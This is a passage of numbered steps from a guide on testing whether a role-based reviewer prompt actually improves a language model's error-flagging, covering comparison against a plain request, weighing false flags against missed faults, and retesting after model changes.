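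2. **Test the candidate prompt against the current one and against itself without the role.** Use the same faulty and clean items for every version, with the same model, output format and tools. Add a version with only a plain request for errors, in case the model no longer needs the rest.

3. **Convert the rates into expected counts for real work.** Divide the number of extra false flags by the number of extra faults found. If a miss costs more than that many false alarms, the candidate is worth using. If an agent will act on the flags, compare the finished work as well.

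4. **Adopt the candidate only if it still comes out ahead when the uncertainty in the rates is taken into account.** If the result could go either way, test more items or keep the shorter prompt. If the candidate's only effect is to make the model flag more readily, reject the role and state the desired threshold directly.

5. **Keep watching after adoption.** Record how many flags turn out to be right, and have people check some of the unflagged items. A falling share of correct flags may mean that the reviewer has become worse, but it may also mean that the work has improved and contains fewer faults to find.

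6. **Test again whenever the model changes.** Keep a private set of items for this, and run the old prompt, the plain request and any new candidate on the new model. A drop in reported faults may only mean that the new model obeys "be conservative" more strictly, so try removing such phrases before rejecting the model. A new output format, new tools or a new kind of document is also a reason to repeat the test.
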